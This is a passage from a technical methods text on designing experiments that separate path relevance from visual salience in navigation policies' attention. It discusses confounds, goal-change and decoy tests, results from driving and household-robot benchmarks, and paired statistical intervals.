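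The crate's width in the image is its real width times f / z, which doesn't depend on x. Both crates are therefore 60 pixels wide at 5 metres and 150 pixels wide at 2 metres. At about 1.9 metres, the outer edge of the off-path crate leaves the image, while the on-path crate stays whole and keeps growing until the robot turns. The crates' average sizes over the episode differ because the average includes large close-ups of the on-path crate and few or none of the off-path crate.

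The two crates also move differently in the image. At a speed of one metre per second and a distance of 2 metres, the off-path crate slides outwards at 112.5 pixels per second, while the on-path crate stays centred and its edges spread at 37.5 pixels per second. A salience model that includes motion may rate the off-path crate as more salient, in which case the experiment has not held salience constant. This matters most for policies that rely on motion, such as the tunnel-flying drones of Rajbhandari and colleagues.

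The crate's size in the image can change the conclusion on its own. Suppose that in the example above the on-path crate covered 6% of the image on average and the off-path crate 3%. A modest difference in average distance is enough to cause this, since in a 640 by 480 pixel image the front of the crate covers 6% at about 2.2 metres and 3% at about 3.1 metres. Dividing each attention share by the fraction of the image that the crate covers gives attention per unit area, which equals 1 when attention is spread evenly over the image.

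| Crate | Attention share | Image covered | Attention per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|
| On path, dull | 0.18 | 6% | 3.0 |
| On path, bright | 0.26 | 6% | 4.3 |
| Off path, dull | 0.06 | 3% | 2.0 |
| Off path, bright | 0.14 | 3% | 4.7 |

After the correction, the dull crate receives one and a half times as much attention on the path as off it, down from three times. The path effect for the bright crate has reversed, with slightly less attention on the path (4.3) than off it (4.7). Averaged over both crates, the path effect is about 0.3 and the salience effect is 2.0, so the same data now suggest that the policy responds mainly to bright objects.

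The corrected figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because dividing by area assumes that an object's attention share grows in proportion to its size in the image, all else being equal. Suppose a policy gave every crate a share of 0.12 however large it looked. Dividing by area would produce 2 for a crate that covers 6% of the image and 4 for one that covers 3%. The smaller crate would wrongly seem to get twice the attention. When the two calculations disagree, the experimenter needs better-matched images.

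In *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-Based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking*, Yao, Salamanca González and colleagues (2026) measured how a video's position affects how well brain signals track it. They recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 14 people who watched videos of stage performers while keeping their eyes on a central cross. A program then used the EEG to pick which of two video segments the person was watching, so guessing would be right half the time. Researchers who use such methods often treat stronger tracking of a video as a sign of more attention. The median accuracy was 0.65 when participants attended to a video in the centre of the screen, 0.59 when they attended to a video that drifted to one side, and 0.55 when they ignored a drifting video.

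Moving the video lowered the median by 0.06, and withdrawing attention lowered it by a further 0.04. Someone who took the signal as a pure measure of attention would have concluded that participants stopped attending as the video drifted away. Some of the drop could be a real loss of attention, because attending to something off to the side is harder. Yao and colleagues gave participants a detection task to keep them engaged but didn't log their key presses, so those can't be used to check.

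A policy can learn to favour the centre of the image, even though a camera has no sharp centre like the eye's. If most of the obstacles that mattered during training were straight ahead, attending to the centre would have worked well, and the resulting bias would look exactly like a path effect.

### Matching size and position

To correct for differences in size, one can compare the crate with other regions of the same shape. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, used this method to test whether eight navigation models attend to the landmarks in their instructions, such as "the black chair". They added up the attribution inside the landmark's outline, then did the same with the outline moved to other places in the image. They counted the landmark as found if its total ranked in the top 5%. Across 60 combinations of model, type of map and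 set of frames, this happened in 11.4% to 65.4% of the 7,228 samples. The method doesn't assume that attention grows in proportion to area, because every outline has the same area.

Sun and colleagues also used matched outlines to test the models' outputs. They painted over the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image, did the same to an area of identical shape elsewhere, and compared how much each edit changed the output. Painting over the whole image changed the output in all 23 configurations, but there was good evidence in only six that the landmark mattered more than the matched shape. Without the matched shape, they might have mistaken a general sensitivity to the image for a response to the landmark. The two shapes are still in different positions, though, and the second may cover something else that the model needs.

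The baseline episode can correct for both size and position. Suppose the crate's outline receives 0.07 of the attention on the empty floor straight ahead and 0.03 on the empty floor to the side. Subtracting these from the shares in the example reduces the path effect from 0.12 to 0.08 and leaves the salience effect at 0.08. This may correct too much, because the robot is about to drive over the floor straight ahead, so some of the attention there is probably task-driven.

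To control for a preference for one side, the experimenter runs the off-path episode once with the crate on the left and once with it on the right, and averages the two. Such preferences do occur in learned policies. In *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) searched for obstacle layouts that let a simulated robot cross an arena in a nearly straight line. The layouts were mostly symmetric about that line for two conventional steering methods, but lopsided for a policy trained to imitate example routes. Mirroring does not control for a preference for the centre, since both off-path positions are equally far from it.

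Curved routes can separate the path from the centre of the image. If the robot has to follow a bend to the left with a radius of 5 metres, a crate 4 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left is on its route but appears 150 pixels from the centre of the image. A crate 4 metres straight ahead appears in the centre, but the robot passes it with about 45 centimetres to spare. At that moment, both crates have the same width in the image. A policy that favours the centre should attend more to the off-path crate, and one that attends to what blocks its route should attend more to the on-path crate. Because the two explanations predict opposite results, this test is more informative than a statistical correction. The test should also include bends to the right, in case the policy favours one side.

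On a straight route, the experimenter can instead look for frames in which the crates match in size and in distance from the centre. Few frames will match by chance, because the on-path crate stays in the centre until the robot turns, and by then the policy has begun its detour. The experimenter can solve this by changing the robot's starting heading. If the crates are 4 metres ahead, one on the path and the other 1.5 metres to the right, turning the robot between 10 and 11 degrees to the right puts each crate a little over 50 pixels from the centre, on opposite sides. Their widths in the image then differ by about 5 pixels. The experimenter uses the same heading in both episodes and adds mirrored runs to balance the sides.

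Changing the goal and leaving the crate in place would keep the first image identical. With any remedy, a single set of episodes could still differ by chance, so the comparison needs many starting points and crate positions.

### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to measure a navigation policy's attention to the same obstacle on and off its path, so the design above combines parts of related experiments. The nearest one tests driving policies and measures their planned routes instead of their attention. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real street images with pedestrians 5 to 12 metres ahead, some in or near the car's lane and others off the road. They digitally removed each pedestrian and compared the routes six policies planned with and without the person. To check the edits, they ran a separate detection program, which found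 the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

For pedestrians who required no reaction, each policy received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that removing the person left the plan unchanged. Five of the six policies scored between 0.44 (a shift of roughly 41 centimetres in the planned route) and 0.78 (roughly 12 centimetres). Where the car did need to react, a second scale, from −1 to 1, measured how much safer the plan became when the pedestrian was present. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the human drivers' routes scored 0.57.

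Most of these policies therefore changed their plans for irrelevant pedestrians and gained almost no safety from detecting relevant ones. Either half of the test alone would have been misleading. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy that can't detect pedestrians would get a perfect 1 for ignoring the irrelevant ones. Only its score of 0 on the relevant ones would reveal the problem. Their comparison is less controlled than the one with the crate, because the pedestrians on and off the road were different people in different scenes. The policies also planned from recorded images, so they couldn't correct their plans while driving.

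*RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a simulated driving benchmark, shows the same danger for a method that does use attention. It tests ten ways of identifying which object on the road is a risk. The test set includes 471 scenarios with no risk, in which no other traffic interacts with the car. One method predicts whether something will influence the car's behaviour and, if so, names the object with the highest attention score.

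| Method | False alarms when there was no risk | Road users found that the car had to yield to | Static obstacles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 4.7% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Everything within 10 metres | 15.2% | 69.1% | 88.5% |
| Random object | 80.8% | 50.0% | 50.3% |

The attention method rarely raised a false alarm, mostly because it rarely flagged anything. It missed nearly all of the obstacles that mattered, and a simple distance rule found far more of them. Until we know from the on-path episodes that the method responds to obstacles at all, the off-path episodes give little evidence that it ignores irrelevant traffic.

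Other experiments place an obstacle on the path but not off it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, built a driving model that compresses each camera image into 16 vectors. They inserted a pedestrian on the road, removed the car in front, or changed the scene to night or to rain, and measured how much the vectors changed. The first two edits, which affect how the car should drive, had strong effects, and the changes in light and weather had weaker ones. This shows that the model isn't simply responding to any large change in the image, but it may still not distinguish a pedestrian in the way from one on the pavement, since a model that reacts to every pedestrian would give the same results. Inserting the same pedestrian beside the road would test that.

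Ho and colleagues made the most complete version of this comparison in their maze experiments, although they studied people and measured awareness and memory. All the obstacles in a maze were the same blue, so colour couldn't make any one stand out. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 seven-obstacle mazes and reported being more aware of the obstacles that mattered for planning the route.

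Position could still have affected what people remembered, so the researchers tested two more groups on the mazes that contained relevant obstacles far from the path. One group of 88 people viewed the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. Another group of 80 moved through the mazes by following a trail of markers, which required no planning. Relevance to the route still helped predict what the original participants remembered after the analysis controlled for the results from both groups. For a navigation policy, an untrained copy of the network, given the same frames, could serve as the viewing group.

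## Changing the goal, the object or its appearance instead

Moving a crate off the path also moves it in the image, and no correction for that is perfect. An experimenter can instead leave the crate where it is and change the robot's goal, which alters the crate's relevance but not the image. Repainting the crate or swapping it for another object changes the image only where the crate appears.

### Keeping the image and changing the goal

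Suppose the red crate stands 4 metres ahead of the robot in the wide hall. In one episode the goal is 8 metres straight ahead, so the crate blocks the direct route. In the other, the goal is 4 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left, and the robot can drive straight there with more than 2 metres between it and the crate. The robot starts from the same place with the same heading, so the first camera image is identical in both episodes. (With a real camera, the experimenter can store one image and give it to the policy twice.)

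If the crate's attention share is 0.26 with the first goal and 0.10 with the second, visual salience can't explain the difference, because the image is the same. The crate's size, its position, a learned association with red, and an attention sink at a fixed place in the image can't explain it either. Any of these may still contribute to both shares, so the 0.10 under the second goal could be due to salience.

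Changing the goal works well when the goal is a pair of coordinates, because the policy receives it as a few numbers, separately from the image. It also allows a simple check on the measurement, since layers that process the image before the goal is added should give identical maps in both episodes. Any difference there suggests randomness or a mistake.

Once the robot moves, the images differ between the two goals. To compare later frames, the experimenter can record one drive and replay it to the policy twice, once with each goal, without letting the policy steer. If the policy has a memory, each replay has to start from the first frame, or the memory will contain traces of the other goal.

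Results from later frames may differ from those at the start. *DeRail* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a vision-language-action model that moves a simulated robot arm. The researchers kept the image and the arm's position fixed, changed only the instruction, and measured how much attention moved:

moved = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / 2

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the attention on patch j under the two instructions. The result is 0 if the maps are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At the start of a task, changing the instruction moved 15.6% of the attention in the view from the outside camera and 16.2% in the view from the camera on the wrist. After the arm had worked on its first task for 24 steps, the same changes moved only 8.4% and 7.4%. The drop occurred in all 12 pairs of instructions, though the test used only one starting layout and one run per task.

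More than 80% of the attention therefore stayed where it was even at the start, and the maps for different instructions shared hotspots. The formula measures how much attention moved but not where it went, so an experimenter also needs each object's share of attention. If navigation policies behave like this arm, changing the goal halfway through a drive could have little effect on attention even when the same change at the start has a large one.

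### Checking that the goal affects the action

If the crate's share is the same for both goals, the policy may be responding to salience, or it may be ignoring its goal altogether. The experimenter should first check that the planned route changes with the goal.

Policies sometimes ignore their goals. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in robots that follow written instructions. If the robots in the training data were asked to go to a door only when a door was in view, the image alone predicts the right action, so the policy can score well in training without using the instruction. *CAST* adds training examples that pair the same image with different instructions and actions. This doubled the success rate in navigation tests in three environments.

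*DeRail* replaced every instruction with "remain still" and counted how often robot arms completed the original task anyway. Four of the five policies did so in 46% to 60% of runs on average. But on the tasks where the scene gave no clue to which one was wanted, none did so in more than 13% of runs. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise reports that robot arms given a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene often repeat the behaviour they learned there. A fair goal-change test therefore needs a starting view from which the robot could plausibly be heading to either goal.

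Scoring the two episodes as a pair also makes sense, as *Labference* (2026) proposes for laboratory robots. A policy that always swerves left would avoid the crate with the first goal and drive in roughly the right direction with the second. To pass, a policy should go round the crate to reach the first goal in one episode and drive directly to the second goal in the other.

### Why the scene needs a second object

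The crate's share of attention could fall from 0.26 to 0.10 because the policy attends to whatever lies in the direction of its goal, not because it treats the crate as an obstacle. The crate lies in that direction in the first episode but not in the second. Attention shares also add up to one, so anything on the left that draws more attention leaves less for the crate.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested whether an agent that could attend to any of 256 landmarks attended to the one on the shortest route. In two separately trained copies, that landmark received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as it would by chance, while the landmark nearest the goal received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much. The first result alone would look like evidence of planning, but the paper concludes that the agent was attending to the area around the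 goal and not working out a route.

In the hall, the experimenter can test for this by adding a second red crate 2 metres beyond the first goal, slightly to one side so that the first crate doesn't hide it. The second crate lies in almost the same direction as the first but can't block either route. Suppose the shares are as follows.

| | Goal straight ahead | Goal to the left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
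| Crate in front of the first goal | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Crate beyond the first goal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 |

A general shift of attention towards the goal should change both crates' shares of attention by a similar proportion. Here the share on the crate that blocks the route changes far more, which suggests that blocking the route itself affects attention. If both ratios were about 2.6, a preference for the goal's direction would better explain the result. The ratios are more useful than the differences because the far crate looks smaller and gets less attention to begin with.

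The far crate doesn't rule out a policy that attends to nearby things in the direction of travel whether or not they are in the way, because the far crate isn't nearby. A third object could test this, such as a sign hanging above the first crate, high enough for the robot to pass underneath.

### Changing the robot's direction

*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* reports a similar comparison, in which attention shifted from one pillar to the other when the researchers manually changed the robot's direction of movement. Colour can't have caused the shift, because the policy receives only depth images.

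The evidence for the shift is qualitative. The researchers show three pictures, for turning left, going straight and turning right, but report no attention shares and no count of how often the shift occurred. The comparison also changes more than the goal. The query that directs this policy's attention combines the goal's relative position with the robot's speed, turning rate, tilt and previous action, so attention could have followed the turn itself, wherever the goal was. Neither pillar has an irrelevant object beside it, so the pictures don't show whether the policy attended to an obstacle or to everything on that side.

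The researchers measured how often the robot reached its goal in simulation. It succeeded in 78.9% of episodes with their attention layers, 68.4% with an earlier attention design, and 50.5% when they replaced attention with a simpler way of compressing the image. Attention helped this policy navigate, but a layer could raise the success rate by picking out open floor or doorways, so these figures are not evidence that the policy selects the obstacles that matter to its route.

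A stricter version would change only the goal's coordinates, using one stored depth image and holding the speed, turning rate, tilt and previous action constant. Repeating it with the goal fixed and the turning rate changed would show how much of the shift comes from the robot's motion.

### Goals given as pictures

Changing the goal is less informative when the goal is a photograph of the destination, because the policy has to compare the photograph with what its camera sees. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) tested several ways of comparing them. Simulated agents that summarised the two pictures separately succeeded in at most 13.2% of episodes. Agents that received the pictures stacked together succeeded in 32% to 45%, and agents with a pretrained network that compared the pictures patch by patch succeeded in 81.7%.

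In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), one attention head of a drone policy appears to link each patch of the goal picture to the matching part of the current view. A policy that does this will tend to attend to things that appear in both pictures, so if the red crate is visible in only one of the two goal pictures, its share of attention may change whether or not it blocks the route.

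The goal picture can also reintroduce salience by including a conspicuous object. In *Omni-IGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) flew a four-camera drone towards a place shown in a photograph that included blue blocks. At the first step, the camera view containing the blocks received 38% of the policy's attention, compared with 25% under an even split, and the drone turned towards it. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the "distinctive blue color" of the blocks. But the blocks were also landmarks for the goal, so the flight can't separate the effect of their colour from that of their relevance. Making them grey in both the room and the goal picture would preserve the match while removing most of the colour contrast.

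The experimenter can use goal pictures taken at the two destinations with the camera facing away from the crate, so that neither picture shows it. Both pictures should resemble the starting view about equally. This makes the comparison fairer, but something in one picture may still happen to match the crate's shape or colour. Written goals have a similar weakness if one instruction mentions the crate and the other doesn't.

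### Keeping the position and changing the object

An experimenter can also keep the route and the obstacle's position fixed and change only the object. This removes position as a confound and tests whether the policy distinguishes obstacles that call for different amounts of care. A child and a cardboard box may block a kitchen equally, but a robot should give the child more room.

*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OSMA-Bench, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. It uses 18 obstacles, six each from three groups: living (such as a baby, a dog and a cat), fragile (such as a vase and a glass of wine) and robust (such as a cushion and a wooden crate). Five kitchen layouts and seven routes give 35 matched combinations, and every obstacle is placed in the same position within a combination. There are 625 tasks rather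 than 630 because the adult human can't be the obstacle on the route where a human is the goal.

OSMA-Bench measures the robot's motion, not its attention. For each task, Bae and colleagues recorded seven features. One is the smallest gap between the robot and the obstacle. The other six, recorded only within 1.25 metres of the obstacle, are the average and the maximum of speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), each divided by the current distance to the obstacle. Dividing by distance makes a given speed count as less cautious when the robot is closer.

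They then averaged each feature over the obstacles in each group and checked whether the robot was most careful around living things and least careful around robust ones. Three groups form three pairs. If there are no ties, the score for one feature in one combination of layout and route is

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / 3

Suppose the robot leaves 30 centimetres beside robust objects, 50 beside fragile ones and 40 beside living ones. Two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. The Semantic Sensitivity Index (SSI) averages these scores over the combinations and then over the features:

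SSI = (τ̄₁ + τ̄₂ + … + τ̄₇) / 7

where τ̄₁ is the average score for the first feature, and so on. An index of 1 means the expected order every time, −1 means the reverse order every time, and a policy that treats all obstacles alike should score about 0.

Bae and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models and two other types of policy, both of which used the same eight vision-language models. In one type, the model picked the robot's next waypoint from numbered points on an image. In the other, it wrote a short program that set a clearance and a speed for each obstacle.

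| Type of policy | Successful runs without a collision | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action | 40.6% to 57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| Picks waypoints | 77.8% to 89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| Writes a program | 94.9% to 99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

The negative scores in the first row are weak evidence that those policies are less careful around living things. To compare models fairly, the index uses only tasks that every model of the same type completed without a collision. For the vision-language-action models, these tasks covered only 6 of the 35 combinations. Over all tasks, these models scored between −0.054 and −0.023, which suggests that they hardly distinguish between the obstacles.

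The program-writing policies did better. They left 16 to 25 centimetres more room beside fragile objects than beside robust ones, but they consistently made the mistake of leaving 4 to 11 centimetres less room beside living things than beside fragile objects. All the models had at most 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on or near a robot, so larger models might behave differently.

### Where the distinction gets lost

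Bae and colleagues then looked for the cause in one of the program-writing policies. When they asked its model only for a suitable clearance and speed, the answers scored 0.98 on a version of the index for such settings. When the model had to write the whole program, its settings scored 0.45 and the resulting motion scored 0.38. Adding safety advice to the prompt raised the motion score to at most 0.51.

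Part of the problem was that the robot could be set to slow down only at distances it would never reach. For example, a program might set a clearance of 50 centimetres around a baby but a slow zone of only 30 centimetres. In the original policy, the speed settings had no effect in any task. When the researchers had the model choose the clearance first and then a slow zone to suit it, the speed settings took effect in 59% of tasks and the motion score rose to 0.58.

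The vision-language-action models were harder to improve. One scored between −0.048 and 0.026 across instructions ranging from a plain destination to explicit warnings. Using another model to choose among four simulated futures raised its collision-free success rate from 37.9% to 44.6%, but its index fell from −0.059 to −0.204, so it did not become more careful around the obstacles that called for care.

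Bae and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the obstacle from the internal features of another of these models, then tested it on a kitchen layout it hadn't seen. Guessing among the 18 obstacles would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time using the vision encoder's output, and 61.7% of the time using the features that the model passes to the part that generates actions.

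Information about the obstacle therefore gets most of the way through this model, even if the robot's motion doesn't reflect it. But the test used only 162 observations from one route and three layouts, and the classifier may have relied partly on clues elsewhere in the scene. The 61.7% also measures the classifier's accuracy, not whether the policy uses the information.

### Measuring attention with OSMA-Bench

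The same scenes could be used to study attention. An experimenter would record the share of attention each obstacle receives and check whether the shares follow the expected order within each combination of layout and route. Position and route couldn't explain a difference in attention between a dog and a wooden crate, but appearance could, because the two differ in colour, outline and texture as well as in the care they require.

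Size is a particular problem because living things tend to be larger than cups and vases, which would probably raise their share of attention. Bae and colleagues reduced the effect of size on their motion measurements by measuring distance from surface to surface, though a large obstacle still leaves a narrower gap. This correction doesn't reduce the effect of size on attention. The experimenter would need pairs that look about equally large and conspicuous, such as a sitting dog and a brown box of the same height and width, and should use a salience model to check the match.

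### Changing only the appearance

Repainting the crate keeps its shape, size, position and relevance fixed, so any change in attention must come from its appearance. This change alone doesn't show whether the cause is contrast or a learned association with the colour. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter can repaint the wall behind the crate as well.

| | Grey wall | Red wall |
|---|---|---|
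| Red crate | High contrast | Low contrast |
| Grey crate | Low contrast | High contrast |

The grey crate in front of the red wall is the most informative case. A policy that responds to contrast should attend strongly to the crate, while one that responds to red should attend to the wall. The red crate in front of the red wall is harder to interpret, because both kinds of policy would give the crate a smaller share of attention than it gets in front of a grey wall. In both low-contrast cases, the experimenter also has to check that the policy can still detect the crate.

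Changes in appearance can greatly affect what robots do. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) reports that the success of every robot-arm agent tested varied with the colour of the objects, and attributes this to reliance on salient colours. Bae and colleagues ran their 625 navigation tasks in two visual styles, with different colours, materials and textures but the same geometry. The policy that chose its slow zone to suit the clearance did almost as well in the second style, with a collision-free success rate of 95.7% compared with 98.1% in the first. But 33 tasks changed outcome, 24 from success to failure and 9 from failure to success.

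Comparing only the overall rates would have hidden more than half of these changes. All 24 new failures involved a child or an animal, and in 15 of them the robot ran out of time without touching anything. On average, the model had set larger slow zones in these tasks, which may be why. The style change affected the whole kitchen, so these results can't be attributed to the obstacle's appearance. Testing that would require changing only the obstacle.

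### Conspicuous decoys

The experimenter can also leave the crate as it is and add something eye-catching that can't affect the route, such as a bright red poster high on a wall. The experimenter then compares the poster's attention share with the share the same patch of wall gets when bare. Any increase is attention that the robot doesn't need for the route. The poster shouldn't change the planned route. If it does, it is affecting the robot's behaviour as well as its attention.

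A decoy needs careful placement so that it stays irrelevant to the task. A robot with an ordinary camera might not be able to tell that a red sticker on the floor is flat and harmless to drive over, in which case slowing down for it would be sensible. A poster near the route could also pass for a landmark if the robot is following written directions.

Another confound is that the policy may never have encountered anything like the decoy in training. A network's response to unfamiliar input is hard to predict, so a bright poster might attract attention because it is unfamiliar rather than because it is bright. Policies can also cope badly with unfamiliar goals. The vision-language-action models in OSMA-Bench reached the goal in 39% to 94% of runs on five of the routes, but in at most 12% when the goal was a door and at most 2% when it was a person. Neither doors nor people were destinations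 in the original version of the navigation task. The goal-change test should therefore use only the kinds of goal that the policy encountered in training.

Repeating the test won't make the decoy familiar to a policy whose weights are fixed after training, although people may learn to ignore a distraction, as they apparently did in Zhang and Cao's search experiment. The experimenter can instead use four decoys to vary familiarity separately from conspicuousness.

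| | Common in the training images | Absent from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | Bright poster of a familiar kind | Bright panel with an unusual pattern |
| Dull | Plain grey noticeboard | Grey panel with an unusual outline |

Salience is the more likely explanation if both bright decoys attract attention and both grey ones don't. If the unusual panels attract attention whether they are bright or grey, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliarity. This test requires access to the training images, or at least a good description of them. Without either, the experimenter can use ordinary objects that were probably common in training, such as posters and noticeboards, and avoid strange ones made for the test.

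Even a familiar decoy can be relevant to the task. If red posters usually hung beside doorways in the training buildings, the policy may have learned to navigate by them. The experimenter should check where and how often possible decoys appeared in the training images, and choose ones that had no consistent connection with the route.

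## Measuring the difference across frames and episodes

Each episode yields a long series of heat maps, whether the experimenter moves the crate, changes the goal or hangs up a decoy. A policy that replans six times a second produces 24 of them during a four-second approach to the crate. To test for a difference, the experimenter has to reduce each episode's maps to one number, compare the numbers within each matched pair, and estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

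### One number for each episode

The experimenter chooses which layer, heads and frames to measure before running anything. Averaging the crate's attention share over those frames gives one number per episode. Subtracting the off-path average from the on-path average then gives one difference per pair, so eight starting points with one pair each give eight differences.

Comparing the pairs frame by frame would seem to give far more data, since eight pairs of 24 frames make 192 differences. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so each adds little to the one before. If the share in one frame has a correlation of r with the share in the next, and the correlation fades at the same rate over longer gaps, a long run of n frames is worth about

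n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent frames. With r = 0.9, 240 frames are worth about 13, and a four-second approach is worth only one or two. Longer episodes don't solve the problem, because every frame in an episode has the same crate position, lighting and background. If a dark doorway behind the off-path crate makes it stand out, it does so in all of them.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for simulated factory robots, gives the same warning about jobs that a robot does in sequence. Each job depends on the state earlier jobs left the factory in, so treating jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. The analysis has to use whole runs as the unit or account for the dependence.

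If a navigation policy makes random choices, the experimenter can run each episode several times and average the repeats before subtracting. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran simulated robot arms three times from each of 2,000 scenes and averaged the three results for each scene before estimating uncertainty, so that the 6,000 runs didn't count as 6,000 different starts.

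### An interval for the difference

Suppose the eight differences are 0.15, 0.09, 0.12, −0.02, 0.08, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.09, and a 95% interval for it is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences (0.06 here), n is the number of pairs, and t is a multiplier that depends on n (2.36 for eight pairs). The result is 0.09 ± 0.05, or 0.04 to 0.14. Zero lies outside the interval, so chance variation between layouts is an unlikely explanation for the path effect. If every frame simply repeated its pair's difference, treating the 192 frames as independent would shrink the interval to about 0.08 to 0.10, although the experimenter would know nothing more about other layouts.

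Another common method is the bootstrap, which doesn't need a formula for the spread. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) uses it to compare configurations of a robot policy on episodes matched on starting conditions and random seeds. A program draws episode numbers at random with repeats allowed, such as 2, 2, 5, 1, and takes those episodes from both configurations. It recalculates the difference, repeats the draw many times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing both members of a pair together keeps the benefit of matching, because a difficult starting position affects both. For the eight crate pairs, the bootstrap would give roughly 0.05 to 0.13, which is a little too narrow because the method tends to understate the spread with few pairs.

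Simulator failures can also leave episodes without an exact match. *ChunkTrust* (2026) compared two ways of running a robot-arm policy, but the simulator failed to build some scenes, and only 62 of 100 combinations of task and setting remained exactly matched. The exact pairs showed a gain of 7.58 percentage points in success (interval 5.08 to 10.08), while the full set showed 6.80 (3.75 to 9.95). According to the paper, the paired interval applies only to the exact pairs. If the simulator can't place the off-path crate in one hall, the experimenter should also drop the on-path episode for that hall and report how many pairs were lost.

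None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. *GreenWAM* (2026) says so about its paired comparison of two trained robot models. To draw a conclusion about a training method, the experimenter has to train several policies and treat each as one observation. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) does this with ten policies per condition and uses 128 test environments only to measure each policy's performance.

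The training algorithm can greatly change what a network attends to. Beylier and colleagues found that agents trained with three algorithms to play the video game Breakout reached similar scores. But agents trained with one algorithm had about 60% of their attribution on the bricks, while those trained with the other two had about 20%. Eight pairs of episodes with one policy therefore show how that policy responds to crates in different places, but they don't show how navigation policies in general respond.

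### What a null result allows

If the experimenter had stopped after the first four pairs, there would have been too little data to distinguish no effect from a large one. The mean would have been 0.085, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.20. That interval includes zero, but it also extends to more than twice the mean from all eight pairs. The four pairs therefore would not have justified concluding that moving the crate onto the path made no difference, or that salience drives the policy's attention.

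To show that the path effect is negligible, the experimenter has to decide beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter. With a tolerance of 0.02, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.02 and 0.02. With differences as variable as these, that would take nearly 40 pairs, even if the mean came out at exactly zero.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* reports an experiment that corrupted the goal information given to simulated agents in 16 settings and measured how often they still succeeded. The success rate never changed by more than 7.6 percentage points, and all 16 intervals included zero. But several intervals extended beyond the stated tolerance of five points, so the paper doesn't claim that the corruption had no effect.

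Evidence that salience drives attention has to come from a difference in attention between bright and dull crates, with its own interval that excludes zero. Even a path effect very close to zero isn't enough, because a policy that spreads its attention evenly over the image would produce the same result, as would a map dominated by attention sinks.

### Replaying a fixed trajectory

Averaging over an episode works only until the robot swerves around the on-path crate, because the two episodes then show different images. One solution is to replay a recorded drive to the policy, as in the goal-change test. If the policy also takes its own earlier actions as input, the experimenter supplies the recorded actions instead.

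*ScaffoldNav* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. Both were built on the same model, but one was also trained to reconstruct distances, walkable surfaces, and passages such as doors and corridor entrances. Jiang and colleagues replayed expert routes through both policies, for a total of 768 turns (one turn is one camera image and one action). They forced the earlier actions, so both policies received the same images and history at every turn. They then read the attention from the last layer, averaged over its heads, at the point where the policy chose its action.

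The policy with the extra training put more attention on words such as "left", "past" and "door" in 68% of turns, and more on passages in the image in 74%. The image score was the share of attention on passages minus the fraction of the image they covered. An advantage of replay is that both policies receive the same image, so this correction for area cancels out when their scores are compared.

Neighbouring turns on one route are not independent, so the two percentages are weaker evidence than 768 independent turns would provide, and Jiang and colleagues report no interval that allows for this. The percentages show how often one policy had more attention on the passages, but not how much more. The routes also came from the training data, where the policy had practised reconstructing outlines of those same passages. The result suggests that the extra training changed attention as intended,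 but attention might be different in a new building.

A simulator can render the same detour twice, once with the crate on the direct route and once with it off to the side, so that each pair of frames has the same viewpoint. The detour must clear both crate positions. The experimenter should recalculate the crate's relevance for every frame, because the crate may no longer block the way to the goal once the robot has moved to one side.

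Replay removes the consequences of the policy's actions. A policy that would have turned left may receive images from a robot that turned right, and these may be unlike anything it would encounter while steering. Replay also doesn't show whether small errors build up or correct themselves. *CHOP* (2026) tested three navigation policies on recorded images and counted how often a planned path came within one robot width of an obstacle. Training on human preferences reduced these near-collisions by 49.7% on average, but the robot never drove the planned paths, so the figure doesn't measure actual collisions.

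The policy has to run freely for an experimenter to measure its behaviour. When Jiang and colleagues let their two policies steer through unfamiliar simulated buildings, the one with extra training succeeded in 64.8% of episodes and the other in 58.4%. Because the policies could take different routes, their heat maps can't be matched frame by frame. An experimenter can therefore use replay to compare attention and free runs to check behaviour. It also helps to log where the policy's chosen action first departs from the recording, and to repeat the analysis using only the frames before that point.

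### Attention and collision risk in a driving study

The choice of unit makes a large difference in *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026), a driving study that used free running. The study compared three simulated driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. It tested them in scenarios of up to eight seconds, taken from recordings of real traffic.

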